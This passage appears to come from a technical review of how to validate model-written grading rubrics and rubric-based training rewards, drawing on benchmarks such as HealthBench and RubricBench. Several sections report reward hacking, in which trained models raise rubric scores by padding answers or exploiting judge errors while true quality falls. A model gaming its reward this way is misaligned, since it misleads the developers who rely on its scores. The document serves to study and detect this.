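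Deng and colleagues also gave the models writing the rubrics expert rubrics from other tasks. Their system, RubricDuo, groups the criteria in those rubrics by shared requirement, such as staying within a budget, and adapts the relevant ones to the new task. It raised accuracy by 9.5 points with Qwen3.5-flash, 6.3 with Qwen3.7-flash and only 1.0 with Qwen3.8-flash. The newest model may have already learned most of what is useful in the examples, but its rubrics were still much worse than the human ones.

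All three models that wrote the rubrics are fast, inexpensive versions, so this rerun doesn't show how large the gap is for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Sound criteria that the experts left out

Qwen3.8-flash had a lower F1 than Qwen3.7-flash but much higher accuracy. It recovered more of the human criteria but also wrote many that matched none of them, which lowers F1 even when the extra criteria are good. Deng and colleagues make the same point about another method in their study, which had a lower F1 than plain prompting but higher accuracy. They suggest that the reference rubric may leave out useful criteria.

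This bears directly on the matching results from RubricBench. Zhang and colleagues compared five published methods for prompting a model to write rubrics:

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall | Unmatched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% | 24.8% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% | 38.3% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% | 28.3% |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% | 31.5% |
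| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% | 38.2% |

The low recall is a serious concern because even the best method missed nearly half of what the annotators considered essential. CheckEval may lead because it starts from general criteria that people chose.

The unmatched shares are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues call them hallucination rates, which is misleading because they partly reflect the length of the rubric. Suppose an expert rubric has five criteria and a generated one has fifteen, five of which match the expert's one for one. The generated rubric has perfect recall, but 67% of its criteria are unmatched, which is close to the figures for OpenRubrics and CheckEval. TICK's 74% is a much worse sign of its quality, because its rubrics contain only about six criteria.

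The way the annotators built the reference also makes unmatched criteria more common. They aimed to list only essential conditions, and the reviewer kept only the criteria that both annotators supported. Like a vote among author models, this rule removes some good criteria that only one person noticed.

Zhang and colleagues' data suggest that most unmatched criteria are not made up. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary individual criteria were, on a scale where 1 means irrelevant or made up. It gave a 1 to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. The generated criteria did worse, but far fewer than 70% of them were rated irrelevant or made up. Expert ratings would be better evidence, because a model rating criteria can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote them.

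The matching adds some error. RubricBench uses a Qwen model to decide whether two criteria match, meaning that they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. The model agreed with people on 79% of 200 sampled criteria. If both labelled about 70% of the criteria unmatched, they would have agreed 58% of the time by chance, which would make kappa about 0.5. That is adequate for comparing methods but too low for deciding which individual criteria to delete.

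To assess the unmatched criteria, a developer could have an expert sort a sample of them into sound additions, harmless extras and mistakes. The developer could then add the sound ones to the reference, making it a fairer test of the next author model.

### Faults in the expert rubrics

The comparison also assumes that the expert rubrics are good, but some aren't. Tkachenko and colleagues reviewed the expert rubrics in their benchmarks before using them as references. They kept Prof Bench's finance, consulting and physics tasks but left out chemistry because its criteria were too vague. Earlier sections described factual errors in expert finance rubrics and weights that may favour minor criteria.

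Redundant expert criteria can also inflate recall. Five of the physicians' 14 criteria for the labour question concern getting the user to a better-equipped facility. One broad generated criterion about transfer might match all five, giving a recall of 36%, while missing everything the physicians wrote about bleeding or the umbilical cord. Merging the overlapping expert criteria first therefore makes recall more informative.

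Skalnes and colleagues measured redundancy by having a model edit a response so that it failed one criterion it had passed. In 53% of cases with HealthBench's expert-written rubrics, the edited response also failed at least one other criterion that the original had passed. All three rubric-writing models produced less redundant rubrics.

The labour rubric may contradict itself. One criterion gives seven points for saying that walking, drinking and "light pressure" can help in a prolonged labour, and another deducts ten for recommending "light abdominal pressure" to stimulate contractions. Unless the physicians meant a different kind of pressure in the first criterion, a response could earn seven points and lose ten for the same advice. A generated rubric would have to repeat the contradiction to match both criteria.

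HealthBench's rubrics also give a fairly weak preference signal in the test that pairs physicians' answers with deliberately degraded ones. Deng and colleagues found that these rubrics scored the physician's answer higher in 56.1% of 255 pairs, close to the 60% that Skalnes and colleagues reported. Rubrics written from the question alone did so in 40.0% of pairs, and RubricDuo's in 52.0%. The gap between generated and expert rubrics is much smaller here than on RubricBench, mostly because the expert rubrics do worse. As discussed earlier, the problem may be the pairs rather than the rubrics.

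On RubricBench, by contrast, people using the human rubrics agreed with the preference labels 92% of the time, which is good evidence that those rubrics captured what mattered in the sampled pairs. Developers should run a similar check before using any expert rubric as a reference, because a low match with a poor reference isn't evidence that the model writes bad rubrics.

### What a comparison covers in practice

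Matching, score correlation and the gap in preference accuracy all require an expert rubric for the same task, but a developer who has one has little need for a generated rubric. In practice, the developer compares rubrics on a sample of tasks and then uses the author model to write rubrics for thousands of others. The comparison tests the author model and its prompt but doesn't directly check the criteria used to grade those other tasks.

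If the author model recovers half of the expert criteria on the sample, it will probably miss about half of the criteria an expert would write for similar tasks, but the developer won't know which ones. A rubric for a new question could be complete or lack its most important criterion, so the developer still needs the other checks to find individual faults.

A model's results on one kind of task may not apply to another. In Deng and colleagues' study, Qwen3.7-flash recovered 40.0% of the expert criteria on RubricBench but only 15.4% on HealthBench, and its precision fell from 41.2% to 29.5%. Longer expert rubrics may explain some of the drop in recall, but a developer who had tested the model only on RubricBench would have greatly overestimated how well it covered physicians' criteria.

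The sample should therefore come from the tasks on which the developer will use the rubrics. If the author model receives some expert rubrics as examples, the developer should test it on others it hasn't seen. Deng and colleagues used 917 RubricBench tasks as examples and kept 230 for testing. The developer should also repeat the comparison for each new version of the author model, since switching from Qwen3.7-flash to Qwen3.8-flash raised recall by 13 points and lowered precision by nearly as much.

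## Testing criteria as targets for training

Most of the checks described so far apply criteria to existing responses. Training is a harder test of the criteria because the model keeps writing new responses and shifts towards those that score highest, whether or not the score reflects quality.

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. One requires the response to explain when a fever needs urgent care. The other nine are easy to meet, such as mentioning fluids or a thermometer. A careful response meets the important criterion and six easy ones and scores 70%, while a careless one meets only four easy ones and scores 40%. The rubric ranks these two correctly. But a response that meets only the nine easy criteria scores 90%. The developer may never have seen such a response when checking the rubric, but training could easily produce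 one.

*CARE* (2026) describes two faults that a model can exploit in training: a loophole in a criterion, and the lack of a criterion for a bad behaviour that emerges only during training. The fever rubric has a different fault, because a response can make up for missing the important criterion by meeting easy ones.

A developer can look for such problems by editing responses to satisfy the rubric or by training a model on it.

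### Editing a response to satisfy the rubric

Skalnes and colleagues call their editing test interventional transfer. Like the comparisons in the previous section, it needs a sample of tasks with expert rubrics:

1. A model answers a question, and a judge scores the answer with both the generated and the expert rubric.
2. The same model edits its answer as little as possible so that it passes every generated criterion.
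3. The judge scores the edited answer with the expert rubric.
4. The developer counts how many more expert criteria the answer now passes and divides by the number it failed at first.

In words, the formula is

share gained = (expert criteria passed after the edit − expert criteria passed before) / expert criteria failed before

In the reverse test, the model edits the answer to fail every generated criterion, and the developer calculates what share of the expert criteria the answer passed before the edit it now fails. In both directions, the developer adds up the counts over all the questions before dividing.

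For example, suppose an answer to the savings question points out that the interest rate is missing but neither calculates a figure nor asks for the rate. It passes two of the three human criteria and fails the one about asking. The generated rubric requires an accurate calculation, so the edit adds a figure based on an assumed rate of 3%. The answer now fails the human criterion against guessed values and still doesn't ask for the rate, a net loss of one criterion. On a second question, the answer fails five human criteria, and the edit fixes two of them. Across both questions, the net gain is (−1 + 2) / (1 + 5), or 17% of the criteria that the original answers failed.

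The overall result is positive even though satisfying the rubric made the savings answer worse, so a developer should also look at the losses separately.

### Easier to make worse than better

Skalnes and colleagues used the same 105 HealthBench questions and three author models (Opus 5, DeepSeek and Qwen) as in their matching tests. The questions cover seven themes equally and leave out the benchmark's hardest subset. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra wrote and edited the answers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each answer three times, with the majority deciding.

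| Edit | Measured change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every generated criterion | Expert criteria gained | 11% with Opus 5's rubrics, not clearly above zero with the others |
| Fail every generated criterion | Expert criteria lost | 55% to 70% |
| Pass every expert criterion | Generated criteria gained | Clearly above zero only with Qwen's rubrics |
| Fail every expert criterion | Generated criteria lost | 40% to 65% |

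The test in the first row is the closest to training. Even with the best author model, satisfying the whole generated rubric reduced the number of failed expert criteria by only 11%. Opus 5's rubrics did better than Qwen's by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 17). They also did better than DeepSeek's by 6 points, but that difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2 to 13).

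Part of the asymmetry comes from the edits. Those that made answers fail every generated criterion cut them to 42% of their original length on average, and an answer that loses more than half its text will probably fail many expert criteria whatever the generated rubric contains. The edits that made answers pass were much smaller and lengthened them by about 46%.

Skalnes and colleagues also edited answers for one criterion at a time, which kept the length much closer to the original. They called a generated criterion irrelevant if no expert criterion moved in the same direction as the edit. By this measure, 82% to 87% of the criteria that the original answer had failed were irrelevant, compared with 47% to 57% of those it had passed. The difference therefore remains when the answers keep most of their text, although edits meant to make an answer fail a criterion still changed about twice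 as many words as edits meant to make it pass.

On the 0-to-9 scale described earlier, similarity to the closest expert criterion averaged about 4.5 for criteria that GPT-5.6-Terra's answer passed and 3.5 for those it failed. A likely reason is that the model already does the obvious things that both physicians and author models include in their rubrics. The criteria it fails are more particular to one rubric or the other. This matters for training because a model can gain reward only from criteria it doesn't yet satisfy.

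"Irrelevant" is a somewhat misleading label. As with unmatched criteria, some irrelevant criteria may be sound but left out by the physicians. Others may be harmful, because an edit that only makes an expert criterion fail also counts as irrelevant. The savings calculation at an invented 3% would fall into this group. Counting the expert criteria that go from passing to failing would help to find the harmful ones.

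### Training runs scored with expert rubrics

The direct test is to train copies of a model on different rubrics and compare the results. Gunjal and colleagues did this with rubrics for about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, then scored the trained models on 1,000 other prompts using the physicians' criteria.

| Source of the reward | Score after training |
|---|---|
| A judge's rating from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
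| The same rating, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| Generated rubrics, written without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Generated rubrics, written with reference answers | 35.9% |

Training with rubrics that a model wrote using a reference answer worked about as well as training with the physicians' rubrics. Rubrics generated without the reference answer were hardly better than having the judge compare each response directly with the reference.

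A difference of a point or so between these scores may mean little, because what appears to be nearly the same set-up as the last row scored 37.2% elsewhere in the paper. The choice of model to write the rubrics also mattered less than one might expect. Without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and rubrics from a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters led to 31.9%. The smaller model's rubrics may have been nearly as good, or the final score may not be sensitive enough to show their faults.

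Shen and colleagues tested RRD, their method of splitting and filtering criteria, by training two small models on 4,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Qwen3-4B's reward rose by 150% to 160% with RRD's rubrics, compared with 10% to 20% with ordinary generated rubrics. But each model was scored on its own rubrics, so the larger rise doesn't show that RRD's rubrics are better. Stricter criteria leave more room for improvement because rewards start lower, whether or not the criteria measure the right things. For example, a reward that starts at 70% of the maximum can rise by at most 43%, and a rise of 160% is only possible from a start below 39%.

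The benchmark scores are better evidence. The table shows results on HealthBench's hard subset and on the safety part of BiGGen Bench, a general benchmark with its own criteria for each task.

| Rubrics used in training | Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | Llama 3.1 8B, HealthBench | Qwen3-4B, safety | Llama 3.1 8B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 55.9% | 37.1% | 75.9% | 70.1% |
| Ordinary generated rubrics | 59.3% | 47.2% | 71.1% | 61.0% |
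| RRD | 61.7% | 49.3% | 79.5% | 70.9% |

On the medical questions, ordinary rubrics produced most of the gain, and RRD added just over two points. The methods differed more clearly in their effect on safety, which was not visible in the medical scores. Training on ordinary rubrics lowered both models' safety scores, by 9 points for Llama, while training on RRD's rubrics did not.

Tkachenko and colleagues later compared RRD with Rubricon, their own method of selecting, adding and pruning criteria. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts with each set of rubrics, using the same recipe. They then used the physicians' criteria to score three responses to each of 500 other prompts. The model trained on Rubricon's rubrics scored 0.0315 higher than the one trained on RRD's, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.0207 to 0.0427).

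That is a relative improvement of 4.5%, with the Rubricon model at about 0.73 and the RRD model at about 0.70. The untrained model would have scored about 0.61, so training on RRD's rubrics produced roughly three quarters of Rubricon's gain. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave both the training rewards and the final scores, but Rubricon kept its lead when GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 rescored the responses. The interval accounts for variation between prompts, but not for variation between training runs with the same rubrics.

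### When the score rises and the answers get worse

All three studies measured success partly or entirely by HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. Two other studies from 2026 found that a model can score higher on these rubrics while its answers get worse in other ways.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes models trained on medical rubrics from RubricHub, which pools criteria written by several models. The researchers scored each model on HealthBench twice, once with the criteria written for each question and once with a set of criteria that physicians had agreed on. The physician-agreed criteria check whether the response makes the right decision for the user, for example by stating clearly that the case is an emergency. After training, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the question-specific criteria but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the physician-agreed criteria.

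One test prompt was "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that the physicians had agreed on, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. On average, the model's answers were four times as long as before training.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar reversal, also with RubricHub's rubrics. They had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare a model's responses from before and after medical training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without a rubric. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness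 by 2.91.

The same trained model's HealthBench score kept rising until the end of training, possibly because both sets of rubrics mostly reward a response for including certain content. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, and 76.1% in HealthBench. Listing facts that a medical answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong, bloated or off the point.

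This makes the favourable results from Rubricon, RRD and *Rubrics as Rewards* harder to interpret. They show that training on generated rubrics can raise scores on expert rubrics, but qualities that neither kind of rubric covers well may still have declined.

The evidence for a decline is also limited because models did all the judging, even where physicians wrote the criteria. Judges without a rubric can disagree sharply. In the science experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs and another in 1%. The medical result is more secure, because both judges preferred the untrained model on the medical questions, as did the judges in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. A blind comparison by physicians would be stronger evidence.

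### Criteria, judge or scoring rule

When a training run goes wrong, the cause may lie outside the criteria. The judge may have given responses credit they didn't deserve, or the rule for combining criteria may have let meeting easy ones make up for failing important ones.

A developer can detect the training judge's errors by scoring the same responses with a stronger judge and the same rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes doing this every 20 training steps, using a judge from another company. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's scores fall, the model is learning to exploit the training judge's errors. This comparison can't reveal a bad criterion because both judges apply it.

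Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often the training judge was wrong when it credited a response with meeting a criterion that the model had previously failed. They counted a credit as wrong if all three stronger judges rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The reversal described above came from the run with the more accurate judge, so poor judging doesn't explain most of it.

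This also matters for Gunjal and colleagues' comparison of rubric sources. GPT-4o-mini gave both the rewards and the final scores, so some of the improvement may reflect answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the scoring rule. In one experiment, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion but grouped the criteria, and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. The score on the physicians' agreed criteria then ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0. Having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score raised it to 36.7. Halving the maximum response length raised it only to 27.1.

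The scoring rule clearly matters, but the researchers go too far in saying that the medical criteria are not to blame. The untrained model scored 54.1, so changing the rule recovered less than 40% of the loss. The researchers attribute much of the rest to credit still adding up across groups. But in another experiment they put all the criteria in a single group, so a response could not make up for missing one, and the score was still only 36.9. Something else must have caused the remaining loss of about 17 points, and gaps in the criteria are an obvious candidate.

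### Reading the incentive before training

The same researchers also found a way to predict some of these problems without an expert rubric or a training run. They made small changes to the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured the average change in reward.

| Change to the answer | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Rewording it without changing the meaning | About +1 |
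| Naming a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Recommending an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 |
| Deleting the most important advice | −0.9 |

If the two effects add up, a model could therefore delete its most important advice, name one more item and still gain about six points. The rubric may have ranked existing answers well because answers that named more items also tended to give better advice, but training can remove that correlation.

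Like planting errors, this test misses whatever nobody thinks to try, but it also includes changes that a model might learn because they earn reward.

### Comparing edits with training runs

Editing answers takes much less computation than training. Interventional transfer needs one edited answer per question for each rubric and direction, or 105 in the HealthBench study. A single run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had 300 steps, each with 64 prompts and eight responses per prompt, or 153,600 responses to judge. Editing for one criterion at a time also shows which criteria have no counterpart in the expert rubric, while a training run gives only a result for the whole set.

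A rubric can look harmless when a model edits one answer to meet its criteria and still do damage in training. The editing model tries to make as few changes as possible, while training favours any answer the judge accepts, including one four times as long.

The edits can also underestimate the benefit. Editing answers to pass every criterion in Opus 5's rubrics recovered 11% of the expert criteria that the answers had failed. In the Rubricon experiment, training recovered roughly a third of the points that the starting model had missed. The two figures come from different models and rubrics, and the second is weighted, so they aren't directly comparable. Nobody has shown that a rubric's result in the editing test predicts the effect of training a model on that rubric.

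A training run measures the outcome directly, but it tests the rubric together with the judge, the scoring rule and the rest of the recipe. Many recipes include a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In one experiment from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a strong penalty prevented most of the harm, but only because the model learned very little, so a developer using that recipe might have concluded that the rubrics were safe.

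To compare two sets of rubrics fairly, the developer should change only the rubrics and repeat each run at least a few times. Retraining to test every criterion is rarely practical, but testing whole categories is manageable. Gunjal and colleagues found that using only the essential criteria lowered the final score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the criteria about mistakes to avoid made no difference. They suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter.

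A short training run may be enough to expose a serious problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* retrained its medical models and tested them along the way. The score on the physicians' agreed criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8, so more than 60% of the drop came in the first sixth of the run.

### Approving a rubric for grading or for reward

A rubric for grading has to sort the kinds of responses that models write now. If the developer wants to detect when a new version of a model gets worse, a lower score should also mean lower quality. The editing results are fairly encouraging for this use, but they also show that the best model for writing rubrics depends on the purpose. DeepSeek's rubrics were about 10 percentage points better than either of the others at detecting that an answer no longer met expert criteria, although Opus 5's had the best result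 as a training target.

A rubric used for reward must also correctly grade responses that score higher than any the developer has seen. A criterion that gives credit for each possible cause named may do little harm in a benchmark if most responses name about the same number, but in training it rewards the model for naming more.

Criteria should also be approved for reward only on the kind of task they were tested on. With ordinary weighted scoring, the models in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lost 28.9 points on the quality measure in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but gained 16.0 in writing. The researchers could not explain the improvement in writing.

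Once a model has trained on a rubric, that rubric is no longer a good way to grade it, because a high score may only mean that the model has learned the criteria. The developer needs other criteria for the final evaluation, and they should cover different qualities. If both sets mostly reward answers for including more, the second will probably miss the same decline in quality as the first.

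## Expert time required and how checks are combined

Developers use generated rubrics mainly to save expert time, so the value of a check depends partly on how much expert time it takes.

### What it costs experts to write rubrics

Several projects with expert-written rubrics report the work that went into them. Chen and colleagues' survey gives totals for HealthBench. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) recruited lawyers and finance professionals, and *LexRubric* (2026) also covers legal tasks. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) developed each of its rubrics for recreating an AI research paper with help from one of that paper's authors. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has expert-written rubrics for long research reports. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote rubrics for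 notes that an AI system drafts from medical appointments.

| Project | Experts | Tasks | Criteria | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | 5,000 | 48,562 | – |
| PRBench | 182 professionals | 1,100 | 19,356 | – |
| PaperBench | – | 20 | 8,316 | Several full days per rubric |
| ResearchRubrics | Three per task | 101 | 2,593 | Over 2,800 hours |
| LexRubric | Three per task | 872 | 12,337 | About $154,000 |
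| Clinical notes | 20 clinicians | 823 | Median of 5 per rubric | 919 hours |

Expert time varies widely. ResearchRubrics took about 28 hours per task, or 65 minutes per criterion, while the clinicians averaged 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, or about three and a half minutes per criterion. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 2,800 hours spent on ResearchRubrics cover the whole benchmark, including the prompts, while the clinical rubrics were short and some clinicians started from a pre-filled draft. LexRubric cost about $177 per task, which also covers reference answers.

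Shah and colleagues also tested the clinicians' rubrics. Each clinician chose the best and worst of three to five notes, then wrote a rubric. The rubric passed only if a judge using it scored the best note above the worst in all three repeated runs. Only a little over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed. Like OpenRubrics' filter, this test gives fairly weak evidence of a rubric's quality, and repeating the runs adds little because the judge gave nearly the same scores each time.

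Shah and colleagues put the cost of generating a rubric at $0.02 with OpenAI's o3, compared with $29.50 for a clinician paid $100 an hour. However, only the clinicians' rubrics had to pass the best-and-worst test. For coding tasks, where the model first explores the software, *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $0.25 per rubric.

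### Editing instead of writing

None of these projects timed experts both editing generated drafts and writing rubrics from scratch, though editing ought to be faster. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, reports that six experts spent about 150 hours on model-drafted rubrics. It says the drafts greatly sped up the work but gives no time for writing rubrics without them.

The closest thing to a comparison of expert time comes from two benchmarks for research reports, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing the 9,430 criteria in DeepResearch Bench II, which a model had extracted from published articles. That is about two and a half minutes per criterion, compared with 65 minutes for ResearchRubrics. The two figures cover different work, so the time saved is probably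 much less than the difference between them.

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measures how much developers edited 50 generated rubrics for judging software fixes. They changed a median of 276 characters per rubric and never had to rewrite a whole one, but in nine rubrics they had to correct factual errors, such as a wrong explanation of what caused the bug. Character counts may understate the expert time required, because an error that takes an hour to find may take only a few words to correct.

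Sharma and colleagues had people write every criterion because reviewers who start from a model's draft may anchor on it. If they are right, editing a draft is faster partly because reviewers miss requirements they would have included when writing from scratch. A fair test would randomly assign tasks to writing from scratch or editing a model's draft, time both, and have another expert count the missing requirements.

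### Every rubric, a sample, or once

Experts can review every rubric, review a sample, or validate an automated screen once and then let it run alone.

At two and a half minutes per criterion, reviewing the 140,000 to 400,000 criteria in one of Gunjal and colleagues' training sets would take roughly 6,000 to 17,000 hours. Reviewing a sample of 100 complete rubrics, or about 1,500 criteria, would take around 64 hours, but it would only estimate how common defects are and leave the unread rubrics uncorrected. The time needed for a one-off validation doesn't grow with the number of rubrics, at least until the tasks or models change.

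Full review is easier to manage for a benchmark. In *Xpertbench* (2026), an expert reworks every model-written draft, at least one other expert reviews the result, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks.

### Three gates in FinProBench

In *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use professionals' documents to replace much of the time they would otherwise need from experts. They collected 1,723 real work products, such as analysts' reports, from 57 financial occupations. A model extracts the standards these documents follow and keeps those that appear in at least 60% of the documents for an occupation. On average, about 65% of a task's criteria come from these standards, and a model writes the rest. Wang and colleagues estimate that this cuts the work per task from about four hours to 35 minutes, but they didn't time anyone.

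Each rubric then has to pass three gates:

1. Automated checks confirm that every explicit request in the prompt has a criterion, that each criterion has a definite scoring rule, and that the criteria overlap little. They also check the criteria against a reference document written by a practitioner.
2. Evaluators apply the rubric to the reference and to weaker or model-written alternatives, and check that it picks up real differences in quality.
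3. Two independent evaluators score the same document. Their kappa has to reach 0.75, and the system revises or removes criteria on which they disagree.

Rubrics that fail go back for rewriting. The evaluators can be experts or models, and expert review is optional. Wang and colleagues used models for the second check and acknowledge that no practitioners independently reviewed the results.

All 20 rubrics passed the first gate. Four judges from different model families gave the same verdict 89.5% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.76. That average only just meets the threshold, so some rubrics could fall below it. Wang and colleagues don't report how many criteria each gate removed, so it is unclear which gates made a difference.

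The second gate also gives the reference an advantage, because the rubric was built around it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and for their main results they used only criteria drawn from other documents. On those criteria, the practitioners' documents averaged 73.7 out of 100 and three AI agents averaged 69.6 to 70.3, with overlapping confidence intervals. The agents may be almost as good, or the criteria may not measure what makes the practitioners' work better. Practitioners would have to compare the documents to settle this.

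The documents seem to help most in specialised jobs. Wang and colleagues compared rubrics with the same number of criteria, written either from the prompt alone or from the documents, and measured how many of the standards in held-out documents each rubric covered. In occupations whose documents are of widely published kinds, rubrics written from the prompt covered 89.2% of the standards and those written from documents covered 90.7%. In occupations that use regulatory or internal formats, the figures were 78.0% and 99.1%. Criteria score well on this test by matching common practice, which isn't always good practice. For example, a risk warning that only the best 30% of analysts include would fall below the 60% cut-off.

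### From 14,450 criteria to 2,600

Luan, Sun and colleagues used experts only once in *FinResearchBench II* (2026). They took 104 questions from users of a financial research service, collected a report on each from ten AI products, and had models write 14,450 criteria based on the reports. They planned to screen these criteria with a panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, but first compared its judgements with those of three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, on 4,052 pairings of a criterion with a report.

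| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| All three models agreed with one another | 3,436 of 4,052 (84.8%) |
| All three analysts also agreed with one another in those cases | 2,867 of 3,436 (83.4%) |
| Models and analysts gave the same verdict when both groups were unanimous | 2,829 of 2,867 (98.7%) |
| Majority verdicts matched, all pairings | 90.4% (kappa 0.81) |
| Average agreement between a model and an analyst | 84.8% (kappa 0.69) |
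| Average agreement between two analysts | 81.1% (kappa 0.62) |

The 90.4% agreement between the two majorities is a better summary than the 98.7% that Luan and colleagues emphasise, because the higher figure leaves out the 29% of pairings on which at least one group was divided. The two majorities disagreed about 390 times. Even so, a model and an analyst agreed slightly more often than two analysts did, so the panel of models seems an adequate replacement for analysts in applying these criteria.

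The panel then screened all the candidates without the analysts:

| Filter | Criteria removed | Criteria left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14,450 |
| All three models agree on all ten reports | 10,763 | 3,687 |
| At least one report passes and at least one fails | 1,087 | 2,600 |

*CalibratedRubric* estimates that ordinary judging errors alone could make a rule as strict as the first filter discard about three quarters of sound criteria. Luan and colleagues accept the loss because they prefer a small set of consistent criteria to a larger, noisier one. They don't report having experts read any of the discarded criteria to see how many good ones were lost. The second filter removed 1,087 criteria, 1,056 that every report passed and 31 that every report failed.

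A more serious gap is that the analysts judged whether reports met the criteria, not whether the criteria were worth having. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that their "gold" criteria are reproducible and informative but not proven correct. The savings rubric's criterion for an accurate calculation could pass both filters, and it could also pass FinProBench's gates if the reference document used an assumed rate.

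The ranking of the products barely changed when Luan and colleagues left out one judge, and it didn't change at all when they skipped the second filter. This is reassuring about the ranking, but if the ranking hardly depends on which criteria are included, its stability is little evidence that any particular criterion is sound.

### When the tasks or models change

Shah and colleagues' study shows how quickly a one-off validation can become out of date. They scored notes from seven versions of the same AI system and compared how different rubrics ranked them using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

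| Rubrics compared | Versions 1–4 | Versions 5–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians' | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.43 |
| A clinician's and o3's | 0.34 to 0.44 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

A developer who validated o3's rubrics on the first version would have concluded that they were clearly worse than a second clinician's, but on the fifth version, which used newer models, o3's rubrics would have done better on the same test.

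Shah and colleagues attribute part of this reversal to improvements in the generated rubrics. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the rubrics apparently stayed the same while the notes changed. Median scores rose from about 84% to 95%, so the rankings depended on smaller differences.

Luan and colleagues likewise measured agreement on Chinese financial questions from early 2026, using specific versions of ten products and three specific judges. They list changes in financial data, subject area and product versions among their limitations. A validation is even less likely to stay valid during training, where the model's responses are meant to keep changing.

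Expert work doesn't really end once the rubric has been validated in *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a system for judging how human-like a chatbot sounds. Experts are supposed to be necessary only until then, but the system still requests new labels from people when a recurring fault doesn't fit the existing criteria.

The initial validation also used easier cases. Lin and colleagues built the rubric from 50 conversations on which three experts agreed about every response, and the judge matched 86.0% of the experts' labels on those conversations. In 178 new conversations, the experts agreed unanimously on only 51.1% of responses. The 86.0% figure doesn't measure how well the judge handles responses on which experts disagree.

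A small validation would catch some of these problems if it were repeated whenever the author model, the judge, the kind of task or the model being scored changes. Shah and colleagues recommend that clinicians keep writing some of the rubrics, to provide a current standard for checking the generated ones.

### Whether experts can be removed

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve generated rubrics, although their own system, Rubricon, needs no human labels. They note that Rubricon relies heavily on signals from models and that its rubrics are far from perfect. What makes a good rubric also varies greatly between datasets, and flaws in responses will become subtler as models improve. They say review still saves an enormous amount of time compared with writing rubrics from scratch, but they didn't measure the saving.

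Luan and colleagues argue that high-quality rubrics don't require experts. They see experts as the main obstacle to evaluating long reports at scale. Their comparison suggests that models can apply criteria about as consistently as analysts.

That comparison supports letting models do the judging, but not letting them choose the criteria, which Tkachenko and colleagues want experts to review. Their case for review is stronger, but reading everything in a large training set would take thousands of hours. Full review is much more realistic for a benchmark of a few hundred tasks. For training, a developer could have experts read complete rubrics from a sample, along with some of the criteria that the automated checks rejected.

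### Human judgments in label-free checks

Checks that need no new labels still depend on human judgments. Rubricon's strong-weak edge relies on someone having correctly chosen the stronger model. Lin and colleagues take an order of four models from public benchmarks that include people's votes, treat it as ground truth, and accept a set of test conversations only if its scores reproduce that order. If a supposedly weaker model were actually better at sounding human, their system would reject test conversations that correctly showed this.

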